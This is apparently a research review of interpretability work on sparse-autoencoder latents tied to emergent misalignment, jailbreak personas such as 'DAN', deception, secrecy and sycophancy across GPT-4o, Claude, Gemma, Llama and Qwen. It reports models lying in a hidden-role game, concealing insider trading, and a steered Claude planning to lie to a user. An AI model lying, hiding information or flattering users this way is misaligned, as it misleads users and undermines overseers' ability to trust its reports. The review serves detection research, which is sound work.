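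The jailbreaks that activate the latent most tell the model to play an unrestricted character. The latent's peak activation separated these prompts from ordinary instructions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and from other kinds of jailbreak with a score of 0.93. Steering GPT-4o towards the latent made it answer like a comically evil character, and steering fine-tuned models away from it reduced their misalignment.

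Most of the other nine latents concern sarcasm or fiction. One is active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice, and another on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. Steering with different latents also leads to different kinds of misbehaviour. The toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas a latent for satire did produce factual errors. No single latent reproduced the mix of misbehaviour seen in any of the fine-tuned models, so emergent misalignment seems to involve several latents at once.

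The toxic persona latent can also help detect misaligned models. Among the models that Wang and colleagues compared, the rise in its activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. Its activation rose even when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the models still scored 0% for misalignment. When they mixed good and bad examples, misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

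This was an easy test for a detector because the researchers already knew what misbehaviour to look for, had prompts that produced it, and compared models before and after a short round of training. When they ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning examples, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100.

They also tested why fine-tuning might activate the toxic persona latent. Steering the original model towards this latent made it better at predicting every set of incorrect advice and worse at predicting almost every set of correct advice. Training on bad advice can therefore lower the model's loss simply by making the latent more active, which also brings out the persona's other behaviour.

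### The assistant persona in GPT-4o

Fine-tuning on bad advice also makes some latents less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the 1,000 latents in the same dictionary whose activation fell most. Many of the most useful ones are active on advice or on answers in question-and-answer text. The latent with the largest drop, which OpenAI calls the assistant persona latent, is most active on instructions and explanations in web text, and on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies in conversations.

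Steering towards this latent reduced both misaligned and incoherent answers to below 1% in all the misaligned models. Many of the latents that restored good behaviour had only a limited effect in the opposite direction, when researchers subtracted them from the original model, but the toxic persona latent works in both directions. OpenAI therefore describes the misaligned personas as causing the bad behaviour and the assistant latents as protecting against it.

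### Llama and Qwen

*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (Arditi and Chen, 2025) reports a search for similar latents in the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Arditi and Chen worked on this in May 2025 and stopped when they learned of OpenAI's study, so their findings are more independent than those of a planned replication.

They fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice and measured how its average activation changed at the last token before the reply. They then ranked the latents by cosine similarity between their decoder directions and this change, and examined the top 200. From these, they chose ten in each model by hand, using labels written by Claude and a steering test with 32 two-option questions, such as whether to return a lost wallet.

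One of the Llama latents is active on prompts that ask for an evil version of "DAN" ("Do Anything Now", a jailbreak character). When steered with this latent, Llama invited dictators and a serial killer to an imaginary dinner party. Other Llama latents are active on "AntiGPT" prompts, which ask the model to do the opposite of what it normally would, and on psychological manipulation. The Qwen latents include ones for sarcasm, cruelty and fictional villains such as Sauron. Removing all ten of a model's latents considerably reduced misaligned answers and left the model coherent, but some misalignment remained.

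In a follow-up check, each model was fine-tuned with three random seeds. In Llama, 145 of the top 200 latents were the same in all three runs, including all ten of the chosen ones. In Qwen, 158 were the same, including five of the chosen ten. But the three runs for each model used the same SAE, so the check doesn't show how often a persona latent would reappear in a retrained SAE.

Arditi and Chen also trained four SAEs for Llama on different mixtures of text. The SAE trained only on general pre-training text yielded far fewer latents relevant to misalignment than the SAEs trained on mixtures that included chat text. The GPT-4o SAE contained persona latents even though it was trained without chat text, perhaps because it has 16 times as many latents and was trained on over 200 times as many tokens.

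Many of the persona latents also became more active after fine-tuning on good medical advice, though usually less so than after fine-tuning on bad advice. This complicates the idea that these latents are a sign of bad training. The researchers were surprised and suggest, with very little confidence, that chat training suppresses the latents so strongly that any further fine-tuning partly reverses the suppression.

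### Four open models

Vetter and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing two fine-tuned versions of each model, one trained on harmful advice and one on good advice about the same subject. This comparison mostly cancels out the changes that any training on the subject would cause. They used medical, legal and security advice, and the harmful answers were subtle rather than openly malicious. They evaluated the models on the same eight selected questions as Betley and colleagues, with 30 answers to each.

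Models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.42% for those trained on good advice. In all four models, latents for sarcasm, manipulation, roleplay and jailbreaks became more active, and latents for crisis support, empathy, refusal and the assistant's identity became less active. Most of the 200 latents with the largest increases had no obvious connection to alignment, and many just reflected the structure of a conversation.

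The team then read the labels and selected 25 to 39 latents per model for steering, 126 in total. Of these, 25 (20%) made an aligned model misaligned while leaving at least 90% of its answers coherent.

| Model | Misaligned after harmful advice | Latents tested | Latents that worked | Label of the best latent | Misaligned when steered with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 25–35% | 29 | 9 | Harmful Jailbreak Persona | 62% |
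| Gemma 2 9B | 17–28% | 39 | 7 | Megalomaniacal Declarations | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23–27% | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic Praise | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21–27% | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian Strategist | 16% |

The 62% is an outlier, since Gemma 3's second-best latent reached only 12.5%. Most of the evidence for a powerful toxic persona in an open model therefore comes from one latent. The rates in the last column are also somewhat inflated, because Vetter and colleagues chose each latent's best strength using the same questions they used to score it.

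As a control, they steered with 50 latents per model, drawn at random from the 200 that had risen most. The best rate for these random latents averaged 0.06% in Gemma 2 and Llama and 0.20% in Qwen. For latents chosen by label, it averaged 4.63% in Gemma 2, 2.22% in Llama and 3.28% in Qwen. They don't report these averages for Gemma 3, the model with the most striking result. In the other three models, the labels clearly helped them find latents that affect misalignment, though most of the labeled candidates failed.

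How much a latent's activation rose did not predict how often steering with it produced misaligned answers. In Gemma 2, a latent for sarcastic praise ranked fourth or fifth by activation increase in all three subjects, yet steering with it produced misaligned answers only 10% of the time. The Gemma 3 latent that reached 62% ranked between 87th and 120th. Activation change was also an imperfect guide in GPT-4o, where six of the ten chosen latents ranked below 200th. Both open-model studies considered only the top 200 latents, a cutoff that would have excluded those six.

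Subtracting Gemma 3's jailbreak persona latent reduced misaligned answers from 35% to 5% in the model trained on harmful medical advice, but only from 25% to 16% in the legal model. Subtracting a latent about space colonies and dystopias reduced the legal model's rate from 25% to 9%, although that latent had been the weakest of the nine at causing misalignment. How strongly a latent causes misalignment therefore does not reliably predict how much subtracting it reduces misalignment.

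### How closely the latents match

The table below groups the effective latents by label and gives, for each group, the highest misalignment rate from steering with any of its latents. Wang and colleagues used different questions and a stricter grader, so the GPT-4o column has no rates.

| Kind of latent | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and toxic characters | Includes the strongest | 62% | None | 7% | 16% |
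| Sarcasm and satire | Several | 11% | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| Grandiosity, control and manipulation | None | None | 36% | 25% | 16% |

Sarcasm latents appear in all five models, and their effect is similar in the four open ones. A jailbreak or toxic-character latent is the strongest in GPT-4o and Gemma 3, but it is one of the weakest in Llama and isn't among the seven that caused misalignment in Gemma 2. On the same prompt, Gemma 2's three strongest latents produced a declaration of godlike power, strict rules about gender, and a call for mass mobilization. Persona latents that cause misalignment therefore recur widely, but the toxic persona is the strongest in only one of the four open models.

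Part of this similarity comes from how Vetter and colleagues selected the latents. They prioritised labels about jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and toxic content because earlier studies had reported such latents, which made them more likely to find similar ones. The random control reduces this concern. If other kinds of latent often caused misalignment, 50 random draws per model should have found more of them.

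Three of the four Llama latents that worked for Vetter and colleagues, and one of the five in Qwen, were among those Arditi and Chen had already reported. Both teams used the same dictionaries, so this overlap is evidence that different searches find the same latents, but not that the latents recur in independently trained dictionaries. The teams also labelled one of the shared Llama latents differently. Arditi and Chen describe it as detecting supremacist and extremist language, while Vetter and colleagues call it "Propagandistic Praise".

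The closest match between a closed and an open model is between GPT-4o's toxic persona latent and Gemma 3's jailbreak persona latent. Vetter and colleagues say the two are similar, and their descriptions support this. Both latents activate on jailbreaks that ask for an unrestricted character, and on web text about villains or other dark characters. Steering also has similar effects. It makes GPT-4o sound like a cartoon villain, and it makes Gemma 3 call itself a harmful assistant and propose cruel plans, though Gemma 3 sometimes adds that the plans are hypothetical.

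This is good evidence that the two latents share a label and an effect, but nobody seems to have compared their activations on the same text. The jailbreak and ordinary prompts behind the scores of 0.96 and 0.93 are public, so an outsider could test whether Gemma 3's latent separates the two kinds equally well. Gemma 3 also has another latent that detects jailbreak prompts but causes much less misalignment. If both Gemma 3 latents scored about the same, the test would show only that Gemma 3 represents jailbreaks, not which latent corresponds to GPT-4o's.

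GPT-4o's assistant persona latent may also have counterparts in open models. In Llama, steering towards a latent for statements about the assistant's role reduced the medical model's misaligned answers from 23% to 2%. A Qwen latent for safety warnings had a similar effect. Researchers could easily check whether the Llama latent, like GPT-4o's, is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply.

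It is unclear why steering worked less well in Llama and Qwen. They are smaller than Gemma 3, but Llama is close in size to Gemma 2, and their dictionaries have the same number of latents as Gemma 2's. The gap may come from differences between Google DeepMind's SAE training and Arditi and Chen's. Llama's best latent still caused about as much misalignment as fine-tuning did, and Qwen was the only model whose best latent caused clearly less.

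The nearest comparison on shared text involves Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated a persona latent in one model. They then had a language model write chat examples based on these documents and fine-tuned the other model on them. Gemma 2 gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time after training on examples derived from Gemma 3's latent, compared with about 4% for examples derived from random documents. In the other direction, the figures were about 6% and 4%. Text that activates a persona latent in one model may therefore push the other towards the same behaviour, but each figure comes from a single training run, and both models belong to the same family.

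Fine-tuning on the web documents themselves didn't cause coherent misalignment, even though it usually made the targeted latent more active. GPT-4o also showed little misalignment after fine-tuning on human-written data, unless its answers became incoherent. In GPT-4o, however, the toxic persona latent barely became more active.

### Directions found without sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also find persona directions without SAEs, which matters because a dictionary may fail to capture a feature the model has. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as malice or sycophancy, that researchers find by contrasting responses with and without the trait. *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, by Runjin Chen (one of the two researchers behind the Llama and Qwen dictionaries) and colleagues, uses these directions to monitor and control traits that develop during fine-tuning. Researchers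 can apply the same method to any open model, but it always produces some direction, so finding one is weak evidence until they show that it affects behaviour and that random directions don't.

Other studies suggest that a single direction in a model's activations can account for misalignment from many kinds of bad training. According to Wang and colleagues, Anna Soligo and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from its average on misaligned answers. Adding the result to an aligned model's activations made it misaligned, and removing it from many misaligned models made them better behaved. Vetter and colleagues cite persona vectors and *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of language models' default persona, as further examples of work that finds such directions without SAEs.

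Nadaf gives the most detailed test of whether a persona exists before fine-tuning, using the chat version of Qwen2.5 14B. Nadaf ran the model on the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious, so any difference in the activations on the response had to come from the description. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated subjects, including code and sports, and summarized each set of differences with four directions.

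The four sets of persona directions had an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 means that they span the same space. Random sets would score about 0.0008. Differences in style overlapped even more between subjects (0.80), but style leaves most of the persona directions unexplained, since the directions shared by the persona sets had an overlap of only 0.18 with those shared by the style sets.

Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

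That is far more than the 16% from the best single latent in Qwen2.5 7B. The model sizes, questions and graders differ, and Nadaf warns against comparing rates from different question sets. Still, the gap fits the idea that Qwen represents such personas but its SAE spreads them over several latents, which would make steering with any one latent look weak.

This evidence comes from a single chat-trained model, so it doesn't show whether the persona directions formed during pre-training. Removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so they may represent more than a general tendency to misbehave.

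## Deception features

Several persona latents are most active on villains and manipulators, who routinely lie, but these latents may be inactive when the model itself lies. A latent labelled "deception" could track at least four things, and the experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemma, Llama and Qwen don't all test the same one.

### Four things a "deception" latent could track

| What the latent tracks | Text that should activate it | Text that should not |
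|---|---|---|
| Text about lying | A news report on a fraud trial | A lie that nobody remarks on |
| A character who lies | A murderer's false alibi in a novel | A dictionary entry for "deceit" |
| A false statement | "The capital of France is Lyon", whether a lie or a mistake | A true but misleading statement |
| The model's own intent to mislead | A reply that contradicts what the model knows, to serve some goal | The model's honest mistakes, and lies it reads in other people's text |

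"Intent" here means only that the model has the correct information but contradicts it in its reply to serve a goal, which may come from the prompt or from training.

Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A developer who wants to catch a model lying needs a latent that tracks actual lying. A language model has to represent lies to predict novels and court reports, so latents that track knowledge of lies or the ability to lie are little evidence about its honesty.

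Earlier work trained simple classifiers on activations from honest and deceptive answers. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) notes that these classifiers may learn to recognise "deception-related text" instead of actual deception. For instance, if every dishonest example began with an instruction to lie, a classifier could score well by detecting the instruction.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues list ten latents under deception and social manipulation, nine of them from the 34-million-latent dictionary. Their labels include people tricking others, people lying about what they have done, and getting close to someone for an ulterior motive. Two of the ten, for expressing an opinion and for empathy, have no obvious connection to deception. A separate list of seven power-seeking latents includes ones for world domination, political revolution and betrayal.

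In the published passages, the "treacherous turns" latent is active on descriptions of a bait-and-switch in a company takeover and of platforms that bring in adverts once they dominate a market. The "biding time" latent is active on film dialogue about waiting for revenge. The secrecy latent is active on covert operations and secret court orders, but also on a person who might have donated to a synagogue under a pseudonym, which is hardly deceptive. None of these passages shows Claude scheming, which is unsurprising because the texts include no conversations with Claude.

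Steering gives some evidence that the secrecy latent can affect Claude's behaviour. When the researchers set it to five times its maximum activation, Claude planned in its scratchpad, where it writes out its reasoning, to lie to the user and keep a secret. They also tried to steer towards secrecy without an SAE, using the difference between average activations on one or two example texts with and without the concept. This didn't work, so the latent captured something that the few examples missed. But the published evidence for the latent's effect is one transcript. It shows that steering in this direction can make Claude deceive, not that the latent is active when Claude deceives without steering.

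*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports only one experiment that starts from a false claim Claude made on its own. The researchers asked Claude to "forget" a word, and Claude said it had, although a transformer can't erase a word that is still in its context. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When the researchers raised it to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. The experiment used a single prompt, and the feature active before the reply was for inner conflict, not deception.

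Templeton and colleagues also looked for latents that were active when a user asked Claude about itself, with questions such as "How do you feel?", but not when the user asked about the weather. One was for people giving a positive but insincere answer, such as "I'm fine". This need not mean that Claude is hiding something, because such answers often follow questions like "How are you doing?" in ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues urge caution about all these latents because it is unclear how the model uses them.

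Many Claude latents respond both to general discussion of a concept and to concrete examples of it, so latents learned from text about deception might also detect actual deception. Researchers have tested this more directly on open models.

### A game that rewards lying

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) adapts the board game Secret Hitler, in which a hidden team tries to get its leader elected. The model's prompt assigns it the role of Fascist Leader and includes a prewritten transcript of five rounds between five players. In round six the model is a candidate, and two players demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying in speeches but state that nobody enforces the ban. Because the prompt states the model's role, any claim to be a Liberal is unambiguously a lie.

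All 38 models lied at least once, though Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10 games. Each model played between 2 and 30 games, so the lying rates are imprecise. All six models that played a version with snails and slugs in place of the political parties still lied.

The prompt opens with an instruction to play ruthlessly to win, so DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that the results don't show that models lie spontaneously. Tests of latents need a clear lie more than a spontaneous one. A bigger problem is that the model is also playing a part, so a latent that is active during its speech could be tracking either the model's own intent to mislead or a character who lies.

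### Silent latents in Gemma Scope

The team searched a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents for labels about deception, then ran examples of the lies through it. Four latents were inactive on most of them:

- 14971, deception and betrayal
- 1741, falsehoods in political speech
- 6442, deception and manipulation
- 10248, misinformation in news contexts

Only latent 5665, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

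The explanation for the four latents' inactivity depends on which part of the text the team checked. The full prompt describes "a game of trust, deception, and dangerous elections", so a latent for text about deception should be active on the rules, even if it is inactive on the speech. If the latents were also inactive on the rules, their labels are probably wrong or too broad. If they were inactive only on the speech, the labels may be accurate, and the latents may track text about lying rather than lying itself.

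It is also unclear whether latent 5665 represents the model's own concealment or responds to the wording of the full prompt, which mentions "secret loyalties" and hidden roles. An honest player would read the same words. To represent the model's own concealment, the latent would have to be inactive when a real Liberal gave the same speech. DeLeeuw and colleagues leave additional control conditions to future work.

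Gemma's deception features were similarly inactive on examples from an earlier experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, concealed insider trading from its managers. Gemma was reading another model's lies, so the test concerned its response to a character who lies, not any intent by Gemma to deceive.

### Steering Llama 3.3 70B

DeLeeuw and colleagues then tried to stop the lying in Llama 3.3 70B, using the snail version of the game and Goodfire's dictionary. They hand-picked over 100 latents by their labels, including ones for deception, scheming and identity, and steered with them at settings from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (maximum). Llama, playing the slugs' leader, still claimed to be a snail when they set any one deception latent to −1. The tool itself worked, since turning down a banana latent stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

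There were three exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally stopped the lie but badly damaged the model's coherence. Raising a latent labeled "articles and linking words in formal declarations", which nobody searching the labels for honesty would have chosen, produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Raising a latent for people falling for trickery could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't.

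Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, got large effects from similar latents in the same model. One of these latents, "tactical deception and misdirection methods", has the same label as a latent that failed to stop the lie in the game. They prompted Llama to focus on its own processing and then asked whether it was conscious. In ten runs per setting, suppressing any of six latents for deception or roleplay made it say yes almost every time, and amplifying them sharply reduced yes answers.

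Nobody can check whether "yes" is the honest answer, so this experiment can't show that the latents control honesty. Berg and colleagues therefore applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama's truthfulness score averaged 0.44 with the latents suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. This suggests the latents affect whether Llama's statements are true. But a model can repeat a misconception without intending to mislead, and the gap could reflect worse answers under amplification as well as better answers under suppression.

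The two studies may not conflict. Berg and colleagues kept steering between −0.6 and 0.6, where they expected it to be most stable, and in some tests they steered several latents together. If Llama spreads deception over many latents, turning down one would do little. DeLeeuw and colleagues did get an occasional honest answer by turning down three. The tasks also differ, since a yes-or-no answer about consciousness may be easy to flip, whereas the game gives the model a role and an instruction to win, which both favour lying.

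### Secrecy in Qwen3 4B

The clearest steering effect in an open model is for secrecy. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) gave Qwen3 4B a random string, told it to keep the string hidden, and had a user ask for it. They studied the model with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an internal block's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input. Starting from words such as "hidden" and "confidential", they traced which latents influenced one another and the reply, and kept 112 that flipped the model's behaviour when steered.

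They then steered with the ten latents that appeared most often across 100 prompts, which reliably made the model reveal the string but not hide it. Subtracting five times each latent's activation made the model reveal the string in every case where it would otherwise have hidden it. Adding the same amount made it hide the string in 21% of the cases where it would have revealed it, but also made it reveal the string in half of the cases where it would have hidden it.

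Suppressing just two latents, one for secrets and one for obscuring information, made the model reveal the string every time, compared with 46% of the time on average for pairs drawn from the other eight. The controls all came from the 112 latents that had already passed a steering test, so they don't show how often equally strong steering along an unrelated latent would make the model reveal the string.

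Lim and colleagues define deception as withholding information because of an explicit instruction. A model that replies "I can't tell you" counts as deceptive by this definition, although it has said nothing false. Their result is therefore evidence about keeping secrets. It resembles the result for Claude's secrecy latent, where raising the latent's activation made Claude plan to conceal something. However, the Claude evidence is one transcript, and the two experiments changed activations in opposite directions.

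### Using every latent as a lie detector

Searching by label can miss useful latents, so another approach is to give a classifier all of them. DeLeeuw and colleagues did something similar with 149 insider-trading prompts, comparing Llama's latent activations when it carried out the trade with those when it refused. A two-dimensional plot separated the two groups clearly. But the four latents they highlight are for quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and trade-execution code. A reply that places a trade contains quantities and trade instructions, and a refusal doesn't, so the plot may only separate trading from not trading, and placing an illegal trade isn't a lie.

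Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, ran a stricter comparison on Gemma 2 27B. They trained the same classifiers on either the model's activations or 131,072 Gemma Scope latents computed from them, using 1,000 examples that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They tested both on four sets from Liars' Bench, a benchmark that counts a reply as a lie only if it contradicts a belief the model has shown.

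The scores below are for the researchers' simplest classifier, and 0.5 is chance. The last column shows a rough ceiling. To estimate it, they asked the model whether its reply had been deceptive, filled in the answer "No", and trained a new classifier on the resulting activations from half of the same test set.

| Test set | What counts as a lie | Activations | Latents | Ceiling, activations / latents |
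|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | Claiming a property the model believes it lacks, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Gender Secret | Denying knowledge of the user's gender after training to know it | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 / 0.78 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question the model can answer | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | Denying hazardous knowledge the model has | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 / 0.76 |

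Classifiers using the latents did about as well as those using the activations, so the dictionary seems to preserve most of what a classifier can use. A clean latent for the model's own deception should have made lies easier to detect, but the dictionary didn't. Both kinds of classifier were near chance on two of the sets.

On the Knowledge Report set, both scored below chance, tending to rate the lies as more honest than the honest replies. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a plain fabrication and a safety-driven denial in opposite ways, though they say the gap between their synthetic training examples and the test sets probably contributes. Judging by the ceilings, information about each kind of lie is often present, but a detector for one kind does not carry over to another. Gemma 2 may therefore have several narrow features for its own lies instead of a general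 one that another model could share.

The comparison covers only one layer, and the researchers ran no significance tests. They give the layer as 31, but Gemma Scope's 27B dictionaries are for layers 10, 22 and 34. If the researchers applied a dictionary to activations from a layer it wasn't trained on, the latents were at a disadvantage.

### What recurs

Latents with labels about deception or secrecy appear in models from four companies: Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemma 2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B, which has similar ones in its transcoders. There is also limited evidence that secrecy latents have a shared effect in Claude and Qwen.

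There is much weaker evidence that a latent for a model's own deception recurs across models. Researchers would first need to find a latent in one model that is active when the model lies and inactive when it gives the same answer honestly. None of these studies has shown that any latent behaves this way, in either an open or a proprietary model, so researchers can't yet look for a match in other models.

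### Bad labels or a missing feature

The failures may be due more to the SAEs than to the models. DeLeeuw and colleagues suspect that the labels are at fault. Labels come mostly from web passages, where deception appears as a topic, so a latent that also tracks the model's own lies might be labeled as betrayal in novels or even, like the one behind Llama's confessions, as grammar. The SAEs may also lack the relevant latents. The Gemma SAE has only about 16,000, and Claude's SAEs were not trained on conversations, so they had little opportunity to learn a latent for Claude misleading a user. Templeton and colleagues add that an SAE might group fine-grained concepts related to dishonesty in different ways, which could change the results.

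A test with matched speeches could separate these explanations. In Secret Agenda, researchers could fix the sentence "I am a Liberal" and change only the speaker and the role:

1. The model says it and is a Liberal.
2. The model says it and is the Fascist Leader.
3. Another player says it, and the model knows that this player is a Fascist.

The model's mistakes on factual questions would provide false statements made without intent to mislead. A latent for the model's own deception should be active only when the model intends to mislead. The researchers should check every latent in the dictionary, whatever its label, and then repeat the test in unrelated scenarios such as insider trading.

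Ten pairs of speeches would be too few to rule out chance. If each of 16,384 latents is equally likely to be more active on the lie or on the honest version, about 16 would be more active on all ten lies by chance. With 20 pairs, the expected number falls to about 0.02.

| Result in the new scenarios | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A latent with an unrelated label picks out the lies | The labels were wrong |
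| No latent does, but a classifier on the raw activations does | The dictionary missed the feature, and a wider one or one trained on chats might find it |
| Different latents pick out different kinds of lie | The model has several narrow features, or the SAE split a general one |
| Neither latents nor raw activations pick out the lies | The layer probably has no general feature for the model's own lies |

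The Gemma 2 27B results fit the last two rows better than the first two, because latents and activations both failed when the kind of lie changed. But that study didn't hold the wording fixed, and it tested classifiers instead of single latents.

Researchers could run the same speeches through a second open model and check whether the latents that pass the test in one model have counterparts in the other. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic would have to run the test itself and publish how active the secrecy latent and the ten deception latents are on each version of the speech.

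## Sycophancy and code-vulnerability features

Researchers can recognise a sycophantic reply without knowing what the model intended, by comparing it with the truth and with what the user wanted to hear. Vulnerable code is even easier to recognise, because a programmer or an analysis tool can check a function for security flaws. Latents for sycophancy and vulnerable code should therefore be easier to match across models than latents for deception.

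### Flattery and false agreement

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic praise, in which the model flatters the user, from sycophantic agreement, in which it repeats a user's false claim although it would otherwise give the right answer. If a user insists that 7 × 8 is 54, a model can agree without praising them, or it can call them brilliant and still answer 56. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), earlier work found that the two behaviours rely on separable mechanisms inside language models, so a latent for praise is little evidence about agreement. A latent could also track flattery only as a topic, such as a courtier praising a king in a novel.

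### Claude's three sycophancy latents

Templeton and colleagues give three examples of latents related to sycophancy in Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Latent | Label | Published passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1M/847723 | Sycophantic praise | Dialogue in which characters flatter an emperor or a master |
| 34M/19922975 | Empathy, or "yeah, me too" | Speakers who share something with the other person, such as being an orphan or wearing braces |
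| 34M/19415708 | Sarcastic praise | Comments that mock someone's intelligence by pretending to admire it |

None of the passages shows anyone accepting a false claim. The empathy latent comes closest to agreement, but mentioning a shared experience, such as being an orphan, isn't sycophantic.

To test the praise latent, the researchers told Claude that they had come up with a new saying, "Stop and smell the roses". Claude normally replies that the saying is well known and dates back to at least the 1800s. With the latent at five times its maximum, it called the user "an unmatched genius" and the saying brilliant. (The figure gives this latent's identifier as 1M/844723, so anyone looking it up should try both numbers.)

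The steered reply shows both kinds of sycophancy: Claude praised the user and accepted that the saying was new. The latent may affect agreement as well as praise, or the praise may have displaced the correction. Testing the steered model on a false claim that gives it nothing to admire, such as a wrong date, would help separate the two explanations. The published evidence is again a single transcript.

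### Flattery latents in Llama 3.1 8B

Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) carried out the most detailed search for flattery latents in an open model, in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*. They used Goodfire's 65,536-latent SAE for layer 19 of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Unlike Claude's dictionaries, this SAE was trained on chatbot conversations.

The prompts came from invented people who described themselves and then asked a question, often a political one. For each prompt, the researchers generated a neutral reply and had a model rewrite it three times, each time more sycophantically. They did the same in the opposite direction, which gave seven levels from −3 (rejecting the user) to +3 (extreme flattery). They then kept the latents whose average activation never decreased from one level to the next between 0 and +3. For example, they would exclude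 a latent with averages of 0.1, 0.8, 0.3 and 1.2 because of the drop from 0.8 to 0.3. They reasoned that a latent whose activation rises with the strength of a behaviour is more likely to help cause it.

Someone who searched the dictionary's labels for "flattery" would have missed most of the latents they found. Bohacek and colleagues therefore wrote new labels from their own data:

| Original label | New label | Words in the passages |
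|---|---|---|
| Technical discussions of icons in programming | Elevating people to revered or iconic status | "icon", "iconic" |
| Philosophical discussions of divine omnipotence | Attributing god-like power to the flattered person | "omnipotent", "omniscient" |
| Spanish feminine articles and determiners | Exaggerated praise of women | "heroine", "queen" |

The new labels may be worse than the old ones. Bohacek and colleagues wrote them from passages that were nearly all flattery, so almost any latent active on that text would look like a flattery latent. All four passages they print for the "icon" latent contain a word beginning with "icon", so a latent for that word would be active on them with or without flattery. Running a museum catalogue of religious icons through the SAE would show which label is better.

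As a group, the chosen latents do activate more on replies with more praise. Across 175 replies, their total activation had a correlation of 0.75 with a language model's ratings of overt flattery, compared with an average of 0.19 for random groups of latents. The correlation was only 0.03 for both conforming to the user's beliefs and failing to correct false assumptions, below the random average for each.

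That is good evidence that these latents concern praise, but weak evidence that Llama has no latents for false agreement, since the replies contained little of it. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating for failing to correct the user was at most 0.32 at every level, probably because most of the prompts asked for opinions and made no false claims.

Removing the latents seems to make Llama less sycophantic. The researchers measured this with ELEPHANT, a benchmark that checks whether a reply validates the user, avoids direct advice or accepts the user's framing. With the flattery latents set to zero, replies showed 33% of these habits on average, compared with 43% with persona-vector steering and 33% with an instruction not to be sycophantic. The size of the reduction is unclear because these averages cover only 50 scenarios, with wide variation, and the comparison has no average for the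 unsteered model.

Layer depth may matter less for this kind of flattery than for most features. Simple classifiers on Llama's raw activations distinguished rejecting, neutral and flattering replies with 95% to 97% accuracy at all 11 layers tested, from layer 5 to layer 29. However, the flattering replies were so extravagant that a classifier could probably have recognised them from their vocabulary alone.

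Claude's praise latent and several of the Llama latents activate on similar text. In Claude's passages, people address a ruler as "your Czarness", and in Llama's, the assistant bows to a "Most Illustrious" user. This similarity is enough to give the latents the same label. Raising the Claude latent adds flattery and removing the Llama group seems to reduce it, which is some evidence that they also have a similar effect. Nobody seems to have published a test of Claude's passages on Llama's dictionary, which would be needed to show a shared activation pattern.

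Claude's sarcastic-praise latent also has the same label as the one Vetter and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B. They measured only the Gemma latent's effect on misalignment, and Anthropic didn't measure that effect for Claude's latent.

### Giving in to the user in Gemma and Llama

Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about agreement in *No Matter Who You Are*. They suspected that chat training makes a model sycophantic by teaching it both to address someone and to please that person, so they looked for latents that mark the presence of an addressee rather than latents about sycophancy itself.

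They built pairs of prompts with the same content but different cues, such as "Respond to what the user says" and "Continue the following text". For each model, they took the two latents whose average activation rose most and fell most when the conversational cue was present. They used Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 9B, Llama Scope for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and Arditi and Chen's SAE for its chat version. Removing one of these latents' directions from a model's weights usually made the model worse at working out who was being addressed in a four-person chat, so the latents seem to be involved in recognising an addressee.

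The researchers then steered the model with the latents. In one test, the model answered a multiple-choice question, the user objected, and the researchers counted how often the model gave up a correct answer. In another, users described conflicts in which human readers had judged them in the wrong. The score is how many percentage points more often the model validated these users than human commenters did.

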